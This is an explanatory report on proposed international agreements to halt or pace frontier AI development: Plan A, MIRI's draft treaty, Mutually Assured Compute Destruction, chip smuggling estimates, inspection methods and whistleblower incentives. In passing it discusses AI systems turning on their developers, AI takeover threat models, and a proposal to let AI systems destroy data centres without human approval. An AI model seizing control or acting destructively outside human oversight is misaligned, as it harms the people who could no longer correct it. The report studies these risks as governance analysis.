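The main reason for allowing any progress is that the agreement might not last. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades. If a halt collapses before anyone has solved alignment, the race starts again. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has a different worry. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting humans and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks Plan A's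 best chance of success is to produce evidence so alarming that leaders shut down development.

### How the terms change the payoffs

| Payoff | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Limits on chips and research make a secret project slow | Rivals share published research and have far more compute than a secret project |
| Chance of detection | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews with researchers | Joint audits of factories and data centres, and public scrutiny of research |
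| Loss if caught | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the compute built since the deal |
| Value of complying | Existing AI services, and possibly security benefits and shared infrastructure | Steadily better AI and a share of the income |
| Fear that others are cheating | Each power can check the other through its own intelligence work and inspections | Each side audits the other's chips |

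Plan A offers much larger rewards for complying, but the growth that funds them also increases what a cheat could gain. In the earlier example, raising the value of complying from 40 to 70 lowered the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 37.5% to about 19%. If the same growth also doubles the gain from undetected cheating, from 100 to 200, the required rate rises to 50%, which is higher than the 37.5% needed without the larger reward.

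### Why governments might join

China's main reason to accept Plan A would be that it is losing the race. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would improve its position, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, predicts that China will see this as AI becomes more capable. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the blogger 1a3orn is less sure. American models are about eight months ahead by 1a3orn's estimate, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other industries. Its leaders may not believe that a few months' lead in AI threatens them, even if it does.

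One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more than it does now. That may be true, but both countries have to be willing to join at the same time, so whichever is ahead needs a reason to join other than its position in the race.

The United States' reason to accept a deal would be fear of its own AI. In interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which a leading power accepted limits to get a deal. He thinks the United States has more reason to restrain itself this time, because nuclear weapons seldom endanger their owner, whereas AI systems would more likely than not turn on their developers under current conditions. Superintelligence could also help a president or a company take power at home. A government that thought these dangers were remote would see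 little benefit in the deal.

Scher and colleagues give the United States a more practical reason to negotiate. They estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years. An American government that wants a long pause therefore needs China to join first, and then almost every other country. The draft agreement would offer smaller countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose sanctions on those that still refused.

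Inspections also make complying less attractive. 1a3orn objects that the monitoring equipment would let governments read almost anything people do with AI. By 1a3orn's account, Plan A would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for AI services that are guaranteed to keep no record of users' requests, but up to 100 billion for services without this guarantee. The authors answer that governments can already look inside data centres and that the plan would still work with much more private use. Changing this limit would probably be wise, because the limit makes the deal harder to sell to the public and seems to add little to the deal's main purpose.

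Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at only 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

If Plan A collapsed after several years, each side would have far more compute than when it signed. MACD is meant to remove the extra compute, so that breaking the deal returns each side to roughly the amount it started with.

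The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If China detected a serious breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres. Because these would be in a third country, Kokotajlo hopes that China could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

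Stopping the messages would be the milder step, since China could presumably resume them after a false alarm. Destroying the buildings is a backup in case the United States has secretly disabled the mechanism on the chips. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state would attack without its rival's consent.

Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", a hardened stockpile that the agreement allows and MACD doesn't threaten. A country could then accept the risk to its new data centres without fearing that it would lose all its compute, and it might be less tempted to build a secret reserve. Inspectors would have to make sure that the stored chips stayed idle, since a covert project could use them too.

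The reserves match what each country had before the deal. In the scenario, compute in 2040 is much more evenly divided than the reserves:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

### What happens if the deal collapses

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the compute built under Plan A to flammable structures that people put up while holding back a fire. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. If people lose control of the fire, it spreads faster than if they had built nothing.

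Davidson takes his growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, a roughly 100-fold increase. It grows fivefold again in the next year and then by about 60% a year until 2040, for roughly another 100-fold increase. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

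Companies would also have published many algorithms that regulators then banned, and a cheat could start using them all at once. More countries and companies would have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion, so the agreement would have to deter more potential cheats.

A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts the 600-fold figure because some steps take time however much compute is available. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, extra chips won't produce the result on the first day. This could make a large difference:

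| Assumption | A one-year explosion would take, in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute makes it five times faster | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Ten times the compute makes it only twice as fast | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Five times faster, but a tenth of the original year can't be shortened | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |

The last two rows are illustrative, and nobody has good data on which row is closest to reality. Even a few weeks would leave inspectors and governments very little time to find a breach, agree that it was serious and respond.

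How much this matters also depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if the risk of extinction would otherwise be 10%, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Davidson thinks the extra compute could make things much worse.

### Would the victim retaliate?

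Plan A addresses this problem mainly through MACD. Davidson, who raised the issue when he commented on a draft, doubts that MACD would work. Detection might take days, and by then a cheat could have finished, or copied its models and algorithms to a safe place. The cheat might also disrupt its rival's forces or fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

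He worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to retaliate. Fear of a counterattack makes nuclear deterrence work, but under MACD it would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States had cheated. Both countries would lose their data centres if China retaliated, but would keep them if it joined the race instead.

The reserves make retaliation even less attractive to China. In 2040 China would have 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%, a ratio of about 1 to 2. If each country destroyed the other's data centres, they would be left with the compute in cold storage, where the ratio would be 1 to 10. China would lose most of its economy's computing power and fall much further behind, and the United States might still have the models it had copied.

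An example with made-up values shows how much China would have to fear AI. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it 20, and an AI disaster 0. Each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. Destroying the data centres lowers the retaliator's payoff by 10 but slows the race, which reduces the chance of disaster to 10%.

If China races, its chance of winning is 36%, which makes racing worth about 49 if there is no disaster. If it retaliates, its chance of winning falls to 9%, and retaliation is worth about 15 after allowing for the destruction and the remaining risk. China does better by retaliating only if it thinks the fast race is more than 70% likely to end in disaster.

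The United States is in a very different position if China cheats, because retaliating raises its chance of winning from 64% to 91%. In the example, retaliating is worth about 73 and racing is worth at most 71, so the United States would retaliate even if it saw no danger in the race.

| Country deciding whether to retaliate | Reserves at pre-deal shares (80/8/12) | Reserves at 2040 shares (35/20/45) |
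|---|---|---|
| China | Retaliates if the risk of disaster in a fast race is above 70% | Retaliates if the risk is above 30% |
| United States | Retaliates at any level of risk | Retaliates if the risk is above 24% |

The example leaves out the cheat's head start and the rest of the world, so the exact percentages mean little. But it suggests that MACD with these reserves would deter China much better than it would deter the United States. If the United States cheated and got caught, it would lose a great deal of wealth but return to a tenfold lead in compute. Reserves closer to the 2040 shares would make China's threat more believable. The United States would probably resist that change because it would permanently lose its lead.

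The best reason for China to retaliate would be to buy time. If the reserves are as large as pre-deal compute, destroying all other compute would slow an intelligence explosion from hours back to about a year. Davidson concludes that MACD is stable only while both governments believe a fast explosion would be unacceptably dangerous, and new leaders may not share that belief.

Retaliation would also have to go far beyond data centres. A cheat that kept its chip factories could quickly build more data centres, and one that kept its robots could quickly build more factories. Plan A would therefore confine chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival could destroy. By the 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying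 most of the economy would be far greater.

A third AI power would complicate matters. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, neither country alone could stop a European breach. China and Europe could also cheat together.

### Automatic retaliation and false alarms

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, so that a government could not back out of enforcing the agreement. But suppose each side's system makes one decision a day and wrongly detects a violation once in 100,000 decisions. Over ten years, the chance that at least one side destroys the other's data centres by mistake is about 7%.

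Governments might reduce this risk by automating only the "continue" messages. A mistake would then shut down the chips for a few hours while people investigated. This would work only if the cheater hadn't disabled the mechanism, so it couldn't fully replace the threat to the buildings.

False alarms are a serious concern because governments could struggle to tell whether a rival had crossed the limit, as with the red lines under MAIM. 1a3orn notes that governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A government might also trigger MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, destroying everyone's compute could help China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that data centres are valuable and, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, vulnerable, which might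 tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them first.

### Limiting hardware first

Davidson instead proposes banning the construction of new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, much less compute would be available for an intelligence explosion.

The main disadvantage is that software progress may produce AI systems that are harder to understand. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Software also leaks more easily to covert projects. Davidson would respond with better security, and with algorithms that need large amounts of compute or run well only on the chips in declared data centres.

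He isn't certain that his alternative is safer, but he argues that it is the better place to start because it is easier to reverse. A government that finds software progress too dangerous can build more data centres, although that takes time, but one that has spent years building them and then finds that it can't verify their use would have to destroy hugely valuable property. The argument is strong if governments can keep software progress slow.

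A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that software is less predictable than hardware and harder to govern, since a new kind of AI might learn from far less data and need far fewer chips. Chips are expensive physical objects that come from a few factories, so inspectors can count them.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader proposed going further and dismantling the chip supply chain, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One of Plan A's authors answered that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but had doubts, mainly about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage while declared projects are advancing with far more compute, but it could eventually put its owner ahead if everyone else has stopped. Limits on hardware therefore make a collapse less dangerous but a successful covert project more dangerous,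 and the better choice depends on which is more likely.

MIRI's draft agreement limits both large training runs and research, so a cheater would have fewer new algorithms to exploit. But factories could keep supplying chips to run existing models, and the chips' owners could use them for training if the agreement failed.

### Who decides what is allowed?

Plan A has detailed rules for inspecting compute but few for settling disagreements about its use. 1a3orn cites an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until China agrees to a ban.

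1a3orn argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes in this way. A government would want to know what happens between the first disagreement and the destruction of its data centres. Voting rules might help, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it.

One author replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and that they would gladly adopt a better decision procedure if someone proposed one. The reply defends Plan A as better than no agreement, but it doesn't explain why a government would accept MACD before knowing how its rival might use it.

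MIRI's draft would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and these two equal members could also deadlock. A deadlock would do less harm there than under Plan A, because the limits on training would stay in place. Under Plan A, the two countries have to keep agreeing on when to raise the ceiling and which new methods to permit. Banning disputed methods by default until both countries approve them would remove some of the danger, though either country could then use its veto to extract concessions.

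### Keeping a democratic lead instead

Some critics would rather preserve the American lead than give it up for an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as 2024 proponents of this strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents.

Davidson applies a version of the argument to Plan A. China is now well behind in both compute and algorithms. Under the deal, it would learn every published algorithm, and the American advantage in compute would shrink from 10:1 to less than 2:1. If the deal then collapsed and nobody carried out MACD, China's industrial strength might help it win the race. Davidson fears this would lead to a single global dictator. Even if both sides destroyed their data centres, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips.

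The case for keeping the lead is strongest if alignment is quick. The estimates suggest that the United States could pause alone for six to eight months before China caught up. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment, and that human researchers might need more than a decade without help from AI. If he is right, the United States would have to choose between losing its lead and building superintelligence before it knew how to control it. A democracy's lead would also be less reassuring if superintelligence let a few officials or executives escape democratic control.

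Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance, but he would like versions that preserve more of the current balance. For example, negotiators could let each country's compute grow at the same rate, which would keep the shares at 80/8/12. China would also gain less by racing after a breach, so its threat to retaliate would be more believable. But China would have much less reason to sign, because Plan A mainly offers it the prospect of catching up.

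## Estimates of how much compute could be hidden and found

MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A both assume that inspectors will miss some chips. How much this matters depends on how many chips a state could hide, how likely other states are to find them, and how long a covert project would take to build a prohibited system. Analysts have published figures for all three, but there is little real data except on chip smuggling.

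### Counting the missing chips

To estimate hidden compute, analysts can add up the chips a country has bought, made and smuggled in, then subtract those that no longer work and those that inspectors have located. The result is the number of chips unaccounted for. Multiplying this number by the chance that a project using those chips would escape detection gives the expected amount of hidden compute.

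Epoch AI found public allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or produced itself. That implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Suppose inspectors had located 1.35 million H100-equivalents in China at that point.

| Step | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
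| Legal imports and domestic production | 1,200,000 | Implied by Epoch AI's figures |
| Smuggled imports | + 660,000 | Epoch AI's median estimate |
| Domestic production missing from the records | + 40,000 | Assumed |
| Broken chips | − 100,000 | Assumed |
| Chips that inspectors locate | − 1,350,000 | Assumed |
| Chips that nobody can place | 450,000 | |

If a covert project had a 25% chance of escaping detection, the expected amount of hidden compute would be 112,500 H100-equivalents. But if one project held all the missing chips, it would end up with either 450,000 H100-equivalents or none. A rival should therefore plan for a one-in-four chance of facing 450,000, a much worse prospect than the average indicates.

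The result is also very sensitive to even small errors, because it is the difference between two large totals. Using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips (290,000 and 1.6 million) in the table gives 80,000 and 1.39 million missing chips, a 17-fold difference.

Some missing chips may not be hidden. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China or somewhere else Nvidia didn't look. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

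### Chip smuggling as a test

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. It estimated diversion by collecting indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, reducing the totals to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaling them up to allow for undiscovered cases. It estimated resale by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two methods should produce similar estimates. The medians were about 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale.

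The biggest source of uncertainty in estimates of diverted compute is the share of smuggling that investigators have discovered. If confirmed cases came to 150,000 H100-equivalents and represented 25% of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. If they represented 10%, it would be 1.5 million, and if they represented 80%, it would be less than 190,000. Epoch AI says it can't tell from the evidence which of these rates is closest to the truth.

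Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. Most of the allegations on the list had not been proven in court when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026. A case against the company Hao Global had led to a plea deal, but it involved only 1,776 chips.

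Other analysts have reached similar totals. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, according to *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. Part of Grunewald and Fist's evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 660,000.

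These estimates support each other less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three totals could be wrong in the same direction.

Smuggling is the best available test of whether governments can keep track of chips, but it differs from a covert state project. Smugglers have to find customers, which makes them visible to journalists, whereas a government would already have a use for its chips. On the other hand, American investigators have had to work mostly from outside China, while under an agreement they could inspect Chinese sites and ask to see Chinese records. The smuggling figures also cover only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries legally, so an agreement that counted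 only the chips inside each country would miss the compute that its companies rent abroad.

### The AI Futures Project's range

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) by diverting chips for a year before Plan A began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project assumes that China would run the diversion well and that the United States would carry out the plan's policies well.

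"Without unambiguous evidence" is a weaker condition than "without detection", because American intelligence agencies might strongly suspect that China had cheated and still be unable to convince allies, or their own president.

Several other figures appear in discussions of the plan, and some of them look inconsistent. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which makes it possible to compare them:

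| Figure | What it refers to | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | Compute diverted in the year before the deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| 98.5% tracked | The remaining 1.5%, which governments can't locate | 3 million | 1.5% |
| 1.5 million | A median estimate for a secret project, quoted in discussion | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 500,000 | The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |

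The 98.5% figure therefore corresponds to a case near the top of the AI Futures Project's range, not its central estimate. The 1.5 million counts H100-equivalents, so its resemblance to the 1.5% is a coincidence. One of the plan's authors added that the 98.5% figure doesn't yet account for detection. This probably means the chance that someone would find the project later, since the range already assumes that China leaves no clear evidence while it diverts the chips.

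The estimates are also percentages of different totals. *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. The AI Futures Project's range is a share of the world's compute, and China has only about 8% of that when the deal begins. If China had hidden 1.5% of the world's compute, its secret stock would be almost a fifth as large as its declared one.

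Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled before 2026. That was about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is above the top of the range. But the same amount would be only 0.33% of the much larger stock in the scenario, and American officials already know about some of the smuggled chips. In absolute terms, the top of the range is 2.8 million H100-equivalents smuggled in one year, about six times Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025.

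A member of MIRI's technical governance team writes that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring under MIRI's agreement, but guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 0.05% to 2.3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, similar to the AI Futures Project's range.

### Why a covert project might need a decade

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the untracked 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A reader in the discussion of *AI 2040* found this hard to believe. The scenario pauses AI development in 2030, about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence, but the reader inferred that the covert project would take until about 2044, and questioned why about one year of work would take 14.

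One author answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. In that branch of the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to declared AI research and development. The covert project has 500,000, or about 1/200 of the declared researchers' compute.

How much having 200 times less compute slows research depends on the returns to compute. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, research would be about 14 times slower, so one year of work would take 14 years. That matches the reader's inference, but the match may be a coincidence because the AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model. Its rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster would give about 40 years.

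Better algorithms could shorten this breakout time considerably. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute is as useful to a covert project as ten times as many chips. Wear has the opposite effect. A reader of *AI 2040* suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use, though MIRI knows of no good estimates. The table below uses Gan's assumption about compute and made-up rates of improvement and wear:

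| What happens to the covert project | Time needed for one year's work |
|---|---|
| Its algorithms and chips stay the same | 14 years |
| Its algorithms become ten times as efficient every five years | about 6 years |
| The same, but its chips last five years on average and it can't replace them | about 8 years |
| Its chips wear out and its algorithms don't improve | It never finishes |
| It obtains algorithms that are 100 times as efficient at the start | about 17 months |

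A shorter project also gives inspectors less time to find it. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they will find a 14-year project about 77% of the time but a 17-month project only about 14% of the time. A leaked algorithm could therefore speed up cheating and also lower the chance of getting caught.

Restricting chips does not prevent researchers from finding such algorithms. MIRI cites early research that found about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But developers often have to test an idea at a much larger scale before they know it works, and a covert project could not run as many of these tests. One reader of *AI 2040* estimates that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both figures might be right if researchers can discover most ideas with little compute but need much more to confirm the most valuable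 ones.

*Introducing Plan A* warns that chips and algorithms may eventually improve so much that someone could train a dangerous system on the kind of hardware universities have. No amount of chip tracking would then be enough, because too many people would have the necessary equipment. This is one of the main reasons Plan A calls for using the time before then to solve alignment.

Governments could reduce their uncertainty about breakout time by running a supervised project with only as many chips as they think a cheat might have. If it made little progress in three years, they would have less reason to fear a covert project. The MIRI author has mixed feelings about this idea, because the supervised project might create the dangerous system that the agreement is meant to prevent.

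### How inspectors would check

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Governments can control where the chips go, change how manufacturers design them, or do both.

An agreement would need inspectors to account for chips, check what declared sites do with them, and look for undeclared sites. Some methods are ready now, but others exist only as designs:

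| Task | Ready now | Needs development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips | Factory and sales records, physical counts, cameras | Location checks built into chips | Records of older chips are incomplete |
| Checking declared sites | Visits, or switching chips off | Network taps, and monitoring built into chips | Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets |
| Finding undeclared sites | Satellites, customs data, intelligence and whistleblowers | Better ways to combine this evidence and test informants' claims | Nobody can prove that a hidden site doesn't exist |

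*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) instead groups ten methods by the cooperation they require. A state can use some on its own, while others require the inspected state to grant access or depend on agreements about advanced hardware. The methods a state can use alone matter most before an agreement and after one breaks down, when its rival is least likely to let inspectors in.

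### Accounting for chips

New chips are much easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of their most advanced processors, and only two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory they need. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count parts at each stage of production, and check that defective parts are destroyed. China's domestic chip industry is an important exception, and its factories would need the same monitoring.

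Once the chips are in data centres, inspectors could count them and install cameras to check that they stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, notes that governments could begin this immediately if they granted physical access. Alternatively, chips could confirm their location remotely, for example by answering a coded message from a trusted computer. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would know that something was wrong but not where the chip was.

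American authorities have secretly put location trackers in chip shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only selected shipments under investigation, so the trackers can expose a smuggling route but can't provide a full count of China's chips.

Changes in export controls also affect the count. The United States reopened a path for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in January 2026, while members of Congress showed growing interest in restricting China's remote access to advanced chips through cloud services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these steps as mixed signals about what the United States wants to achieve. Legal sales help verification by creating records and reducing the demand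 for smuggled chips, but they also add to the compute that China could use if an agreement failed.

Records of who uses the chips would also help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "know your customer" scheme, in which suppliers have to identify their customers, because the US government otherwise cannot know how China is using its compute. ChinaTalk also cautions that H100-equivalents reflect only a chip's peak speed, so two stocks of chips with the same total might not be equally useful for training a large model.

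### Checking declared sites

Baker and colleagues say that inspectors of a declared site have to know whether the owner has described its work accurately, whether that work follows the rules, and whether the site is doing other large-scale work that the owner has not declared.

The simplest check is to switch the chips off and confirm that they draw no power, but then nobody can use them. At the other extreme, chips could classify the workloads they run and report forbidden training, but MIRI expects this to take years to develop and secure.

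*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes an approach in between, in which inspectors would put taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps would compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later choose some of the fingerprints and ask for the original data. The owner would send these data to a secure facility, which would check them against the rules without revealing them to the auditor.

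Such audits could work even if they covered only a small part of the traffic. If 1% of a data centre's records would reveal forbidden work, an auditor who checked 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But the taps monitor only the wires they are attached to, so inspectors would still have to watch what people carried out of the building.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the inspections that would reassure rivals most can also expose the most secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* is partly a response to this problem. The tradeoff is especially difficult for military systems, and the Oxford report's summary warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. It adds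 that governments could make later agreements easier by investing now in research that reduces the cost of inspections and the risk to secrets.

### Finding undeclared sites

Finding one secret data centre is enough to prove that a state cheated, but inspectors who find none still can't prove that it complied. The Oxford report calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

Searches that find nothing can still reduce suspicion. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that its rival has a covert project, and that a year of searching would find such a project half the time. The government should lower its estimate to about 11% after one year without a discovery, and to about 3% after three. But a government that overestimates its inspectors' abilities will lower its estimate too quickly. If each year's search would find a project only 10% of the time, the estimate after three years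 should still be about 15%.

Interviews with AI researchers, which MIRI's draft proposes, could also help expose a covert project. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and thinks probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. The draft's author guesses that algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its current pace if the top 500 researchers stopped.

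MIRI also suggests placing auditors permanently inside former AI research organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. An auditor could confirm that a company had switched from developing stronger models to building products with existing ones. Auditing would become less effective if AI systems did most of the research, because a covert project would need fewer experts.

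### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

A whistleblower can report what satellites and chip records would miss, such as a project's purpose. People who work on a covert project know about it from the start, so they could also report it before it reaches a dangerous capability.

Even a small chance that any one person will talk can make a large project risky. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 0.05% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% a year and 63% over ten years. If better incentives raise each person's chance to 0.5%, the annual chance of at least one report rises to 63%.

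Protecting informants can encourage reporting as much as paying them more. An engineer might see a 50% chance that inspectors will confirm a report and pay a $5 million reward, and a 20% chance of being identified, with consequences as bad as losing $20 million. The expected reward is $2.5 million and the expected loss is $4 million, so the engineer keeps quiet. Doubling the reward would change that decision, as would an anonymous reporting channel that halved the risk of identification or an offer of asylum that made the consequences half as bad.

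If a government could imprison the engineer's family, hardly any payment would be enough unless the family were protected too. Rewards alone would therefore probably work best in countries where whistleblowers are already fairly safe. An agreement could require every member to let employees contact international inspectors privately, and could treat retaliation against them as a violation.

These incentives can slow a covert project even if nobody reports it. Managers who fear informants will hire fewer people and tell each person less, which makes research harder. AI could weaken this effect by reducing the number of people a project needs. If each person had a 0.05% chance of reporting the project each year, a project that needed 20 people instead of 200 would have only about a 1% annual chance of exposure.

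Rewards would also attract false reports. Suppose inspectors receive 200 reports, of which two are true, and their initial checks let through 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. They would then have about 12 cases to investigate, of which only about 15% would be real violations. Inspectors could discourage false reports by paying only after they had confirmed a violation, but a state could still use false informants to get its rival's military sites inspected.

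The same protections could support alignment investment in declared companies. If a lab relabelled product work as safety research, its engineers would probably know long before an auditor did. They might be more willing to report it if the law protected their jobs and gave them a share of the fine.

### Starting early

A simple example shows how much delay weakens chip tracking. Suppose inspectors can eventually locate 99.9% of the chips they have tracked from the factory, but only 95% of chips made before tracking began. If tracking begins on the day of the agreement, inspectors will fail to locate 5% of all chips. If it begins three years earlier and the world's stock doubles every year, only an eighth of the chips will predate tracking, and inspectors will fail to locate about 0.7% of the total.

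One of Plan A's authors considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has automated the coding in AI research. A cheater could then hide a copy of a system that can already improve itself, and would therefore need fewer chips and people. The author thinks the plan looks very good if it begins a year before coding is automated, as in the scenario, and even better if it begins earlier.

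The drawback of acting early is that states have to accept inspections before they are sure the danger is real. But some early steps require no agreement. The United States could start keeping better records of where its companies' chips go without asking China for anything in return.

### Who makes the estimates

The AI Futures Project and MIRI both advocate agreements that would be less attractive if states could easily hide large amounts of compute, and each group had to judge how well its own proposal would work. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, and both acknowledge considerable uncertainty. The AI Futures Project says members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan.

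There is a different reason for caution about the CNAS figures. Grunewald and Fist use them to argue for stronger action against smuggling, and that argument depends on the problem being large. Epoch AI's estimate is easier to check because it lists its cases and assumptions, though it relies on many of the same news reports.

Governments may have better figures that they keep secret. ChinaTalk hopes that the United States has a credible private estimate of China's compute, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Governments could also test their inspectors. One team could hide a known number of chips around a cooperating country, and another could try to find them using only the methods an agreement would allow. This would give a measured detection rate to replace the guesses borrowed from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

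## Experiments, war games and surveys

In the models of races and penalties, people work out what each option would bring them and choose accordingly. Researchers can test whether real people do this by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the same games. The stakes are usually a few pounds, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to a change in payoffs than of what a government or company would do.

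### An AI race for small stakes

Few experiments have put human players in an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the direct evidence as limited. For their own experiment, the researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

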